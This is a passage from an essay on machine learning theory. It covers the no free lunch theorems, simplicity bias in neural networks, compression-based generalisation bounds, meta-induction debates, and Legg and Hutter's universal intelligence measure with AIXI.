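Goldblum and colleagues used bzip2, an ordinary compression program, to compress a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 MB and LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, to 8.36 GB. The probability that uniformly random data would compress as well as the reviews did is below 10 to the power of −1,292,913,987. When the researchers shuffled the data first, the reviews compressed only to 836.7 MB and the speech only to 9.69 GB. Keeping the data in its original order therefore reduced the compressed size of the reviews by more than half, but that of the speech by only about a seventh.

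### Classifiers as compressors

The no free lunch theorems for learning concern labels, so the relevant quantity is the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels when given the inputs. Any classifier that gives probabilities can compress labels through arithmetic coding, a standard technique that uses about log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome to which the classifier gave probability p. The coin predictors were scored this way earlier.

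Suppose that, of a million photographs, half show cats and half show dogs. A plain list of the labels takes a million bits. If a classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 90% every time, and is right nine times in ten, its predictions can be used to encode each label it gets right in 0.15 bits and each label it gets wrong in 3.32 bits. That averages 0.47 bits per label, or about 469,000 bits in total. If the classifier itself takes 100,000 bits to describe, this still saves 431,000 bits. With only 10,000 photographs, the same classifier would save about 5,300 bits on the labels but still take 100,000 bits to describe, so it would not show that the labels can be compressed.

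Random labels can be compressed by k bits with a probability of at most 2^(2−k). A classifier of any size that beats guessing on a large enough data set is therefore strong evidence that the labels are not random. Memorising the labels doesn't compress them, because the classifier's description then has to include them.

Goldblum and colleagues turn this reasoning into a no free lunch theorem of their own. If n labels are uniformly random among C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p satisfies

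CE(p) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) × (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + log₂(1/δ) + c).

CE(p) is the classifier's *cross-entropy* on the data, the average negative natural log of the probability it gives the correct label. Uniform guessing among C classes gives a cross-entropy of ln C, and c is a small constant that depends on the programming language. On a million random two-class labels, a classifier that takes 10,000 bits to describe can reduce cross-entropy by only about 1% compared with guessing. This theorem covers the training examples and holds for almost every individual set of random labels, whereas Wolpert's theorem leaves out the training examples and averages over all labellings. A small classifier therefore can't even fit a typical set of random labels, let alone predict labels outside the training set.

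Real labels, by contrast, can often be compressed. The researchers took tables from OpenML, a public repository, and removed examples until all classes in a table were equally common, so that a classifier couldn't save bits by favouring the most common class. They trained a small network on each table, letting its parameters vary in at most 2,000 directions, and then rounded the resulting numbers. The code for the network and for decompression took about 2.5 kilobytes. On most of the tables, the compressed labels, the network and the code together took far less space than a plain list of the labels. Networks designed for images gave the same result on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred categories.

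### Do the networks prefer simple answers?

Compressible labels show that simple answers exist, but not that networks tend to find them. To test whether they do, Goldblum and colleagues took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links, turned each column into a pixel, and gave the result to a convolutional network, the kind designed for images. Neighbouring pixels were unrelated, so the network's built-in assumptions about images were useless.

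They judged the results with a bound that combines training error with simplicity. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the trained classifier's description in bits and n is the number of examples. For a classifier of 5,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the square root is about 0.13 at 95% confidence. The bound holds for every distribution of cases, even one with random labels, but there no short classifier has a low training error, so it promises nothing useful.

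On the tabular data, the bound came close to the actual test error, and the researchers concluded that a preference for simplicity explains almost all of the network's success. But their training method forced the network into a short description, so some of the simplicity came from the method. The experiment therefore supports the slightly weaker conclusion that an image network contains simple solutions to problems about airline delays, and that training can find them.

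Their tests on language models measure the preference for simplicity more directly. They built number sequences from addition, multiplication and integer division, using only the number 2 and the position i in the sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. They measured a sequence's complexity by the number of operations in the smallest formula that produced it, from 0 to 7. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as their complexity rose. Its largest version, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

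GPT-3 had learned from text that people wrote, and people write simple sequences more often than complex ones. The researchers therefore also tested GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters and no training. It generated strings of ten bits, and they measured each string's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. The model generated simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones.

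With strings of 100 bits, the effect of the untrained network almost disappears. Uniformly random strings have an average complexity of 98.36 by this measure. The table gives the averages over 100,000 strings from each model.

| Model | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The untrained models differ from chance by about 0.36. With so many strings, the difference is statistically certain, but it is at most 1% of the difference between trained models and chance. By this measure, which detects only exact repetition, nearly all of a language model's preference for simplicity comes from its training data.

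### One learner for many problems

People often cite the no free lunch theorems as a reason to choose a different learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues reply that this choice can be automated. Suppose someone compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. Their bound guarantees, with more than 99% probability, that this model's error on new cases is less than 3.4 percentage points above its error on the held-back ones. Their formula gives a smaller figure, 2.4 points. The bound stays small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models, and the natural logarithm of 100 million is only about 18.

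This bound doesn't conflict with Wolpert's tie between cross-validation and its opposite. It guarantees that the winner's score on the held-back examples is close to its score on new ones, but not that either score is good. If the labels were random, the best of the 100 million models would score close to chance on the held-back examples and, as the bound implies, about as badly on new ones.

They also combined two image classifiers into one learner biased towards the smaller one. The smaller classifier, GoogLeNet, classified 93.8% of CIFAR-10 correctly but only 69.8% of ImageNet, a much larger collection. The larger, ViT-B/16, scored 72.0% on CIFAR-10 and 81.1% on ImageNet. The combination scored 93.9% and 81.1%, matching the better of the two on each. But on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0%, about three points below GoogLeNet.

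Wilson, who also worked on the 2024 paper, calls this kind of preference a *soft inductive bias* in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). The learner can represent almost any function but chooses a simple one if the data allow it. In his example, a 15th-degree polynomial with larger penalties on the coefficients of higher powers of x did at least as well as ordinary 2nd-degree and 15th-degree polynomials on three problems, at every amount of data he tried. Ebtekar and colleagues note that such methods guarantee a good result only if the preference happens to suit the problem.

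Wilson also reports that larger networks often compress into smaller files after training than small networks do. He suggests that, as a network grows, the parameter settings that give simple functions take up a larger share of the settings that fit the data. He cites an experiment in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its training examples, and that network predicted new cases about as well as one trained in the ordinary way. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) offers a related explanation. Many training methods penalise large parameters, and the paper argues that keeping their overall size small already strongly favours short programs.

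### How strong the preference has to be

These experiments show a preference for simplicity alongside good predictions, but they don't prove that one causes the other. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, varied the strength of the preference and measured the effect.

The researchers worked with functions that turn seven bits into one. There are 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. They trained a ten-layer network on the correct outputs for 64 inputs and tested its predictions for the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such set of 64, so a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the rest. They varied the strength of the network's bias toward simple functions by changing the spread of its random starting parameters. A wider spread makes an untrained network behave more erratically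 and weakens the bias.

The network with the narrowest spread made far fewer errors than one with a spread eight times as wide when the target function was simple, although both fitted the training data perfectly. Both did badly when the function was very complex. Mingard and colleagues point out that, averaged over all functions, both would do only as well as the random learner, as the no free lunch theorems require.

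The researchers estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. It still failed, because the number of functions with complexity K grows like 2ᴷ. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely in total. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total at level K grows as 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 100 are together about a million times as likely as functions of complexity 0. A learner with this weaker preference nearly always finds a complicated function that fits the training data by accident.

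They then multiplied each complexity level's probability in the untrained network by how well functions at that level fit the data. The result closely predicted the functions that training found, which is evidence that the preference was present before training and that training mostly preserved it. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks with wider spreads and more layers also made more errors. Those problems are too large for the full calculation, so the explanation for them relies on the resemblance to the small case.

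### Training on nothing but programs

If the data that people collect shares structure with the output of short programs, a model trained only on programs should predict that data to some extent. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two networks that started from random parameters.

In each round, a generator network writes programs in a minimal language, a computer runs them, and a learner network practises predicting the output one byte at a time. The generator earns a reward when the adjustments that a program's output would cause in the learner line up with the direction in which the learner has recently been changing. Output that the learner has already mastered would cause hardly any adjustment, and random output would cause adjustments in unrelated directions, so the generator earns little for either. If it were rewarded simply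 for writing programs that the learner finds hard, it could earn reward by adding random bytes.

The learner never trained on natural data, yet its predictions of text, photographs, speech, melodies, computer code and DNA improved steadily as the researchers used more computing power. The predictions improved about as fast as other researchers have measured when training directly on such data. But the level they approach is worse, because facts about a particular world can only come from that world.

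Two comparisons show that simplicity alone doesn't explain this result. One baseline drew programs at random, with shorter ones more likely, similar to Solomonoff's weighting. It could draw the same programs but improved much more slowly. Among 164 million random programs, the researchers found none that printed Fibonacci numbers or powers of 3, whereas the generator produced both kinds within 512 rounds. The other baseline used artificial grammars, which suit language. It did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

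The evidence is preliminary. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters. The researchers chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by checking predictions on web text and DNA, so some information about natural data reached the models. When ordinary training started from a self-play model, it needed 421 million bytes of CIFAR-10 data instead of 588 million, but most of the advantage in accuracy was gone by the end.

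### Who chose the problems?

The objection that people select data they can make sense of applies to these experiments too. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that simplicity may owe part of its success to how people classify things, collect data and assemble data sets, rather than to the world itself. A table about airline delays has columns for things that somebody thought would affect delays. People label photographs "cat" using brains that can compute the label from the image, so a classifier of moderate size must exist.

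This objection doesn't make it plausible that problems are uniformly random. Suppose people had examined a trillion random labellings, about 2⁴⁰, and kept the most compressible. The probability that any of them could be compressed by at least k bits is at most 2⁴⁰ × 2^(2−k), so a saving of even 100 bits would have a probability below 2⁻⁵⁷. Selection from random labellings therefore can't explain a large data set on which a classifier saves hundreds of thousands of bits.

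Selection can badly distort estimates of how common simple problems are. If people publish only the one table in a thousand that is predictable, every published table will compress, and an average over them will give almost no information about the other 999. Goldblum and colleagues admit that nobody can be sure their observations will hold for all data sets. Whether past successes justify any expectation about data sets not yet tested is a separate question.

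### What compressible labels leave out

A data set can have simple labels even when its inputs are complex. A short program may be able to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph, but it can't reproduce the exact grain of the image. Other parts of the world may be completely unpredictable.

Pure randomness in a test lowers the ceiling on scores but doesn't change how agents rank. If 40% of the questions are coin tosses, every agent averages 0.5 on them. Agents that score 0.9 and 0.7 on the remaining questions then average 0.74 and 0.62 overall. The ceiling falls from 1 to 0.8, and the gaps between agents, and between each agent and the ceiling, shrink by 40%.

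Some data, such as the output of a cryptographic generator, have a short description that is hard to find, so an agent with more computing power may predict data that another can't. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most current language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input. They therefore can't run many simple algorithms, and they fail on some simple problems with recursive structure. Such problems can have low complexity and still leave a large headroom.

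### Whether simplicity is the best preference

Learners much better than neural networks could exist even though networks and real problems share a preference for simplicity. In the geometric picture, this shared preference means that the networks' arrow points roughly the same way as the world's, but it doesn't determine the angle between them.

One difficulty is that "simple" can describe almost any preference. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some simplicity bias. Mingard and colleagues' result is informative because they measured complexity in specific ways. They used Lempel–Ziv compression for the seven-bit functions, and for the handwritten digits they estimated how densely the boundaries between a network's categories are packed. They rely on other work for the claim that such image collections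 are relatively simple. *Solomonoff induction* accepts that a match between a network's preference and real data may be significant, but maintains that the preference is still a restrictive assumption like any other.

A preference for simple functions can also be too strong. Mingard and colleagues expect that this would make complex functions hard to find, though they could not strengthen the preference much in their own networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which studies functions that depend on whether certain bits contain an odd or even number of 1s, cites work in which transformers failed to learn from noisy data because their simplicity bias was extreme.

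Even on ordinary data, the simplest rule that fits may be the wrong one. Suppose that most photographs of cows show grass. The rule "grass means cow" might take 100 bits to describe, plus 0.5 bits to encode each label, while a rule that recognises the animal takes 10,000 bits plus 0.1 per label. The grass rule gives the shorter total below 24,750 photographs, and the animal rule does above that. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that networks on a partly artificial test switched from simple features to complex ones in the same order as an ideal compressor, which minimises this total. More data helped when it ruled out a shortcut like grass, but hurt when it made a complicated, unreliable clue worth learning.

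*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that have resisted solution for decades. If a very small network solves such a problem, it has probably found a shortcut, even if it also does well on held-back examples from the same dataset. A shortcut is a pattern that holds in the dataset but not in general. The paper uses small networks to detect these shortcuts so that a larger network can learn something else.

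## Whether experience can tell us which environments to expect

The structured-world reply relies on past successes. Physicists have found compact laws, ordinary software compresses real data sets, and neural networks designed for images can do well at predicting airline delays. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a typical version of the argument. It holds that our world is "massively structured" and that the no free lunch theorems contradict our experience by making general learning look futile.

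There is strong evidence that the problems people have already met have structure. But an agent's future score depends on problems nobody has met yet, and concluding that those will also have structure requires an inference from experience. That inference faces the circularity problem that Henderson traces to Hume.

The philosopher Schurz (2023) describes the circular argument for induction in *In Search for Optimal Methods*. Induction has succeeded in the past, so by induction it will succeed in the future. He credits Wesley Salmon with noticing that counter-induction, the rule of expecting the reverse of what the past suggests, can be defended in the same way. Counter-induction has failed in the past, so by counter-induction it will succeed in the future. Each argument is valid by its own rule, so neither gives anyone who doubts the rule a reason to adopt it.

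### Two scientists with the same favourite learners

In machine learning, people usually use cross-validation to choose a bias from experience. Averaged over all targets, cross-validation does no better than its opposite. Wolpert later illustrated this with two scientists who have the same set of favourite learners. Scientist A picks the learner with the best cross-validation score, and scientist B picks the one with the worst.

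The four-bit task shows how they tie. The two candidate learners are Majority, which predicts whichever bit was more common in its data, and Minority, which predicts the rarer one. Given three bits, each scientist holds back one bit at a time, has both learners predict it from the other two, and adds up the scores. If the other two bits differ, there is no majority and each learner gets half a point. The scientist then uses the chosen learner to predict the fourth bit from all three.

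| First three bits | Majority's score | Minority's score | A predicts | B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 001, 010 or 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 011, 101 or 110 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A is right on the eight sequences with an even number of 1s, and B is right on the eight with an odd number. A is therefore always right if only 0000 and 1111 can occur, but always wrong if only the four sequences with exactly one 1 can occur, even though it did everything that good practice recommends.

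Wolpert (2021) uses the same two learners in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* to prove that such a distribution must exist for larger problems too. Majority and Minority always disagree, so whenever one does better than chance, the other does worse.

Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer B's method, and he says that functions on which B wins are difficult to produce. But the preference for A's method can't come from the held-back data, since both scientists have the same data.

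### Learning from past problems

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no free lunch theorem applies to learning from whole problems as well as from single cases. It still applies when a person uses hundreds of past problems to learn which biases tend to work and then uses those biases on the next problem.

Suppose there are N problems, each a function from n inputs to k labels, so there are kⁿ possible functions for each problem. Suppose, generously, that the learner sees the first m problems in full. If we number the problems and treat each number as an input and its function as the label, we get a single learning problem with N inputs and kⁿ labels, so the earlier count applies. The unseen problems can turn out in k^((N−m)n) ways, and each possible function comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of them.

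For example, take a hundred four-bit sequences, and suppose that Repeater has been right on the first 99. The hundredth can be any of the sixteen possible sequences, and each is consistent with the same number of possible worlds. Repeater is right on eight of them. Its record is no evidence about the next sequence unless we already think some series of problems are more likely than others.

Adding a procedure for deciding whether a formal method suits a problem doesn't help either. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that someone then has to decide whether that procedure is suitable.

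Evolution seems to be a counterexample. Microbes billions of years ago presumably knew very little, and their descendants learn well. Ebtekar and colleagues test this idea with a toy model in which each creature in an infinite population is born computing one of their functions on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day brings a number x, and only the creatures whose function maps x to itself survive. The first three days bring 4, 8 and 11.

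If every function is equally common at the start, one creature in 19 survives each day, so one in 6,859 is left after three days, all with perfect records. On the fourth day the number is 0, and again only one in 19 of them survives. The dead include the creatures that compute the cubic from the earlier example, which returns 9 for 0.

A small initial bias changes the result. Suppose that one creature in a thousand initially computes f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly over all functions. After three days, that type makes up 87% of the survivors, and 88% of all survivors live through the fourth day. If survival had required the cubic instead, the first three days would have gone the same way, but fewer than 1% would have survived the fourth, which is worse than chance. Selection strengthened the initial bias in both cases, but it could not have created a bias from a uniform start.

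Ebtekar and colleagues think that the real starting point was not uniform, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, which makes simple functions more common. This may well explain why evolved creatures learn, but it doesn't justify trusting their biases without further assumptions, since people learned about molecules by induction.

The cubic is also a numerical version of what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after the date. In the same way, f(x) = x and the cubic agree on 4, 8 and 11 and differ on every other number. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain the riddle, even if we were guaranteed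 that induction works, we would not know how to do it, because the past always contains several patterns that lead to different futures. Arguing that the world will stay structured because it has been structured likewise leaves open which structure will continue, since a world in which emeralds stay grue is also structured.

### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the sceptical conclusion depends on a misleading picture of learning algorithms. In the theorems, an algorithm is a rule that takes only data. Many standard methods also need a *model*, which can be a set of hypotheses, a prior distribution or a list of learners to choose from. Cross-validation, for example, gives no prediction without such a list. On this view, one can ask whether cross-validation makes good use of whatever list it is given, but it makes little sense to ask whether the world suits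 cross-validation in general.

That question has a mathematical answer. Suppose that n examples are independent draws from one fixed source. A scientist trains m learners on half of them and picks the learner that does best on the other half. Its expected error, counting all cases and not only unseen ones, is at most the expected error of the best learner on the list plus

√(ln m / n).

With two learners and a thousand examples, the margin is 0.026. The same analysis shows that someone who picks the worst performer ends up close to the worst learner on the list. So, judged against the learners on the list, A's method is better than B's for any source. With three examples, as in the bit task, the margin is too wide to guarantee much.

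This guarantee, like the earlier one for the best of 100 million models, is compatible with the tie. Most functions on a large set of inputs have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, so these functions make up most of the uniform average. Majority and Minority both have errors of about one half on them, so A and B have nearly the same error, even though A still gets close to the better learner and B to the worse one.

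Sterkenburg and Grünwald also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober's criticism of Hume. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. A person who classifies oatmeal relies on assumptions about oatmeal and may have no view about whether nature as a whole is uniform.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that their argument doesn't defeat the sceptic. Any answer to why the model is a good one relies on an earlier inference, which has its own assumptions, and so on. This replaces Hume's circle with a chain of local assumptions that has no obvious end. One of these assumptions is that the data are drawn independently from a fixed source. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that justifying a learning algorithm's conclusions outright reduces to the original problem of induction, which the theorems don't make any deeper. They also admit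 that deep learning is a hard case for them, because it is unclear where the method ends and the model begins.

### Following the best available method

Schurz (2016), in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction*, takes the theorems more seriously as a sceptical threat, calling them "a radicalized version of Hume's induction skepticism". He tries to show only that a certain kind of induction does about as well as any available method, not that induction will succeed, since in some possible worlds no method does.

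Hans Reichenbach made a similar argument about ordinary induction in 1949, but a clairvoyant could in principle predict better than ordinary induction does. Schurz therefore applies induction to methods instead of events. His *meta-inductivist* watches the track records of all accessible methods and bases each prediction on the predictions those methods make. If a clairvoyant predicts better than scientists, the meta-inductivist will eventually follow the clairvoyant.

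The simplest version copies whichever method has the best record, and an adversary can ruin it. Suppose there are two methods, and whichever one the meta-inductivist copies is wrong in that round while the other is right. The two take turns in the lead, so each is right half of the time and the meta-inductivist never is. Schurz's preferred version instead predicts a weighted average of all the methods' predictions, and the weights depend on how much better than the meta-inductivist each method has done. For any sequence of events, its success rate after n rounds with m methods is at most

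1.77 × √(ln m / n)

below that of the best method. With ten methods, the gap is at most 0.085 after a thousand rounds and 0.0085 after a hundred thousand. This shortfall is the meta-inductivist's regret, and the bound on it needs no environment distribution.

Schurz then returns to ordinary induction. Scientific methods have had better records than the accessible alternatives, so a meta-inductivist should favour them. He argues that this isn't circular, because the case for following track records now rests on a theorem rather than on past success.

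The bound and the no free lunch theorems are compatible. Suppose the meta-inductivist follows Repeater and Switcher through a hundred predictions, where a prediction of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the bit is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. Averaged over all sequences, every predictor scores 50, including the meta-inductivist. The better of Repeater and Switcher averages about 54, but which one is better depends on the sequence. The meta-inductivist scores at least 85 if the bits never change and at least 85 if they always alternate, while Repeater and Switcher each score 0 in one of these cases. It scores below 50 on some irregular sequences, but it never falls more than 15 points below the better of the two.

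Wolpert accepts the bound but objects in the 2021 paper that it compares methods head to head, sequence by sequence, while the theorems compare each method's separately averaged score. He says head-to-head free lunches exist but give no reason to prefer one method to another, because standard Bayesian decision theory considers only expected scores. He also thinks the bound has little bearing on actual science, where researchers consider only a few theories at a time and don't switch after every new result. For any meta-inductive method, there is also an opposite method that succeeds under some distributions where the original fails.

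Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that the opposite method wins only while the meta-inductivist has no access to it. Once the opposite method joins the pool, the meta-inductivist's success rate approaches that method's rate wherever that method is the best. This is correct, but the enlarged pool needs a new meta-inductivist, which has an opposite of its own. Belot proves results of this type for infinite sequences, where some methods have an "evil twin" that succeeds only where they fail. Schurz's claim therefore depends on its restriction to accessible methods.

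The two also disagree about Wolpert's uniform average over all possible distributions, which Schurz, like Sterkenburg and Grünwald, regards as a further assumption. He has a point, because the result depends on what the uniform average is taken over. If it is taken over all distributions on whole sequences of coin flips, past flips are no guide to the next one, and the probability of heads after four heads is still 1/2. If it is taken over the possible biases of a single coin, the result is Laplace's rule, which gives another head a probability of 5/6.

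Wolpert took Schurz to favour the second kind of average and objected that thousands of physics experiments support equal weights on patterns instead. Schurz denies ever favouring that average. He adds that a prior, in his sense, is what someone should believe before any evidence, while the experiments concern objective probabilities. Wolpert's objection relies on experience, so it can't settle what someone should believe before having any experience.

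Both sides make concessions. Schurz acknowledges that his meta-inductivist suffers some regret in the short run and will do badly if it has only incompetent methods to choose from. In 2020 Wolpert suggested that head-to-head differences might one day give a reason to prefer cross-validation to its opposite. As advice, Schurz's argument seems stronger to me, because a limit on regret is useful when nobody knows the distribution. But it doesn't show which environments to expect or how much headroom there is. A meta-inductivist can have almost no regret against ten poor methods and still be far below the ceiling.

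### Whether there is a ceiling, and whether anyone can know it

None of these replies justifies a belief about future environments without assumptions. Whether a ceiling exists in the actual world is a separate question, because the inner product formula uses the probabilities with which problems actually arise, not anyone's beliefs about them. If the bit in the repeat-or-flip world repeats 90% of the time, the ceiling is 0.9, even if nobody knows that figure or could defend a guess at it.

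Sterkenburg and Grünwald would object to the word "actually", because they see no good reason to think that the universe has an objective distribution that generates learning problems. But the point doesn't depend on such a distribution. Someone can specify a period, a way of scoring and a weight for each problem that will arise in that period. What happens then gives every agent a definite total score, even if no one can predict it. The weights and the scoring are still choices, as the relativist says.

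A ceiling defined this way can be trivially high. If the only problem is the sequence 0001, a rule that predicts 1 after 000 gets a perfect score by luck. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about an engineer choosing a program. Of all the programs she could have written, the best is one that already contains the test answers. A useful ceiling therefore has to limit what an agent may have built in, as well as its data and computing time. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring predictors that are accessible from the information one already has.

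No claim about the ceiling can be justified without assumptions. Whether someone says that humans are close to it or far below it, they need an assumption about which problems will arise. Predicting tomorrow's sunrise needs one too, so the theorems can't be a reason to reject one of these claims and keep the others. But some claims assume more than others. Generalizing from a thousand exam questions to the next thousand by the same examiners requires assuming less than generalizing to problems that no person has yet thought of.

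## Weighting environments by simplicity, and the choice of reference machine

One very weak assumption about future problems is that some unspecified computer program generates them. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter built a measure of intelligence on this assumption. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they gave more weight to environments generated by shorter programs. Once someone has chosen the computer that runs the programs, the measure gives every agent one score, which fixes one ranking and one ceiling. The choice of computer matters little in the long run for an agent that only predicts, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for agents that act, it can turn the best agent into almost the worst.

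### Universal intelligence

The measure has the same form as generality, with a particular choice of weights:

Υ(A) = Σ_E 2^(−K(E)) × V(A, E).

The sum runs over all environments that a program can generate. In each round the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

- V(A, E) is the total reward that agent A can expect in environment E. Later rewards count for less than earlier ones, which keeps the total finite, and Leike and Hutter scale it to lie between 0 and 1.
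- K(E) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits.
- 2^(−K(E)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, the chance of typing that program by tossing a coin ten times.

The weights add up to at most 1 because no program is the beginning of another.

Program lengths depend on the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the programs. A universal computer can simulate every other computer. Suppose a machine has only two programs. Program 0 generates a world where the second bit always repeats the first, and program 10 generates one where it always flips. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so Repeater scores 1/2, Switcher scores 1/4, and the ceiling is 1/2. On a machine that swaps the two programs, Switcher scores 1/2 and Repeater scores 1/4. Real universal machines have infinitely many programs, but they can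 also differ in which environments get the short ones.

The agent with the highest score is AIXI, which Hutter defined in 2000. It mixes all environments in proportion to their weights and takes the actions with the highest expected reward under that mixture. Every agent, including AIXI, scores strictly between 0 and 1, because some program generates a "hell" where every reward is 0 and another generates a "heaven" where every reward is 1.

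No program can compute AIXI's actions in general, but computable agents can get arbitrarily close to its score. If the first k rounds account for all but a thousandth of the discounted total, a lookup table of AIXI's actions in those rounds scores within 0.001 of the ceiling. Building the table requires knowing those actions first, so it is of little use, like the program that already contains the test answers.

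### How large the free lunch is

When problems are weighted by program length, learners no longer all have the same expected error. For problems with two labels, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proved this in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. They showed that, for a fixed number of unseen cases, some learner has an expected off-training-set error below 1/2 if the total number of cases is large enough.

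Lattimore and Hutter's learner predicts 1 for every unseen case if all the labels it has seen are 1. For any other data it gives a constant answer, chosen so that its expected error there is at most 1/2. The function that equals 1 everywhere has a short program however many cases there are, so its weight stays above some fixed amount. A function that equals 1 on the training cases and 0 on an unseen one generally needs a program that also specifies where the exception is, which takes more bits as the number of cases grows. If the always-1 function has 1% of the weight and all the functions with exceptions share 0.01%, the learner's expected error is at most about 49.5%. Lattimore and Hutter call the result "extremely weak".

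A learner that picks the simplest function consistent with its training labels has a much stronger guarantee. If the training cases are a random and fairly small sample of all the cases, the learner's error is at most roughly 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the true function in bits and m is the number of training cases. For a function of 1,000 bits and 100,000 training cases, that is about 2%, ignoring constants of a few hundred bits. The bound holds for each simple function, not just on average over functions.

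The training cases have to cover the problem well. In their example, the sixteen four-bit strings, in order from 0000 to 1111, are each labeled with their first bit. A learner that sees only the first eight labels, all 0, concludes that the label is always 0 and gets the other eight wrong. The learner's preference for simplicity causes the error, since the constant rule is slightly simpler than the true one.

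In search, the advantage is even smaller. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, by Lattimore, Hutter and Tom Everitt, weights each function by 2 to the minus its complexity and proves that search algorithms no longer tie when the search space is large enough. The proof compares functions that are 1 at a single point, the "needle", and 0 everywhere else. A needle at the first point takes a fixed number of bits to describe, however large the search space is, but a needle at at least one other point takes at least log₂|X| − 1 bits, where |X| is the number of points. The two functions have the same histogram but different weights, so Igel and Toussaint's condition for a tie fails.

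The same needles limit how much any algorithm can gain:

1. About log₂|X| bits are enough to specify any needle's position, so each needle function has a weight of at least some constant divided by |X|.
2. There are |X| such functions, so together they hold at least a fixed share of the weight, however large the search space.
3. The needle functions form a closed set, so if they have equal weights, every algorithm needs (|X| + 1)/2 looks on average.

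If needles have 1% of the weight, search takes at least about 5,000 looks for a million points and 5 million for a billion, averaged over all functions. Random search also needs looks in proportion to the size of the space, so no algorithm can beat it by more than a constant factor. That factor might be huge, since the needles' guaranteed share of the weight could be extremely small. But a preference for simplicity doesn't make search efficient, because a function can be easy to describe and still hard to search.

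These results are also open to an objection that follows from Wolpert's work, that weighting problems by simplicity assumes a particular prior and any free lunch comes from that assumption. On a finite set of problems, weights that lean slightly towards complex functions would instead favour the learners that do worse under simplicity weights. Lattimore and Hutter concede that simplicity is a bias towards certain problems, but they call it universal because it favours no kind of structured problem over another. The argument for simplicity weights in the search paper is that, if some unknown program generates the function, it is more natural to treat all programs alike than all functions. One way to do that is to type programs at random, but the probability of producing a given function then depends on the computer that runs them.

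### What changing the machine costs a predictor

For prediction there is a limit to the cost of a bad choice, which comes from a short proof about mixtures. Loss is again the number of bits a predictor needs, log₂(1/p) for a sequence to which it gave probability p. Let ν₁, ν₂ and so on be predictors with positive weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to at most 1. The mixture gives a sequence x the probability

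ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ νᵢ(x).

1. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w ν(x) for any predictor ν with weight w.
2. Taking logarithms and changing the sign gives log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(x)) + log₂(1/w).

A mixture's regret against a predictor to which it gives weight w is at most log₂(1/w) bits, even if an adversary chooses the data. For a weight of 2^(−100), that is at most 100 bits in total, or 0.0001 bits per prediction over a million predictions. If a mixture gives 1,024 specialists equal weights, its regret against any one of them is at most ten bits. The same bound holds for Solomonoff induction, which uses a mixture of all programs.

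The *invariance theorem* limits the effect of the machine in a similar way. Suppose that U and V are universal computers. Since V can simulate U, there is an interpreter, a program of some length c, that lets V run anything written for U. Putting the interpreter in front of U's shortest program for x gives a program for x on V, so

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c.

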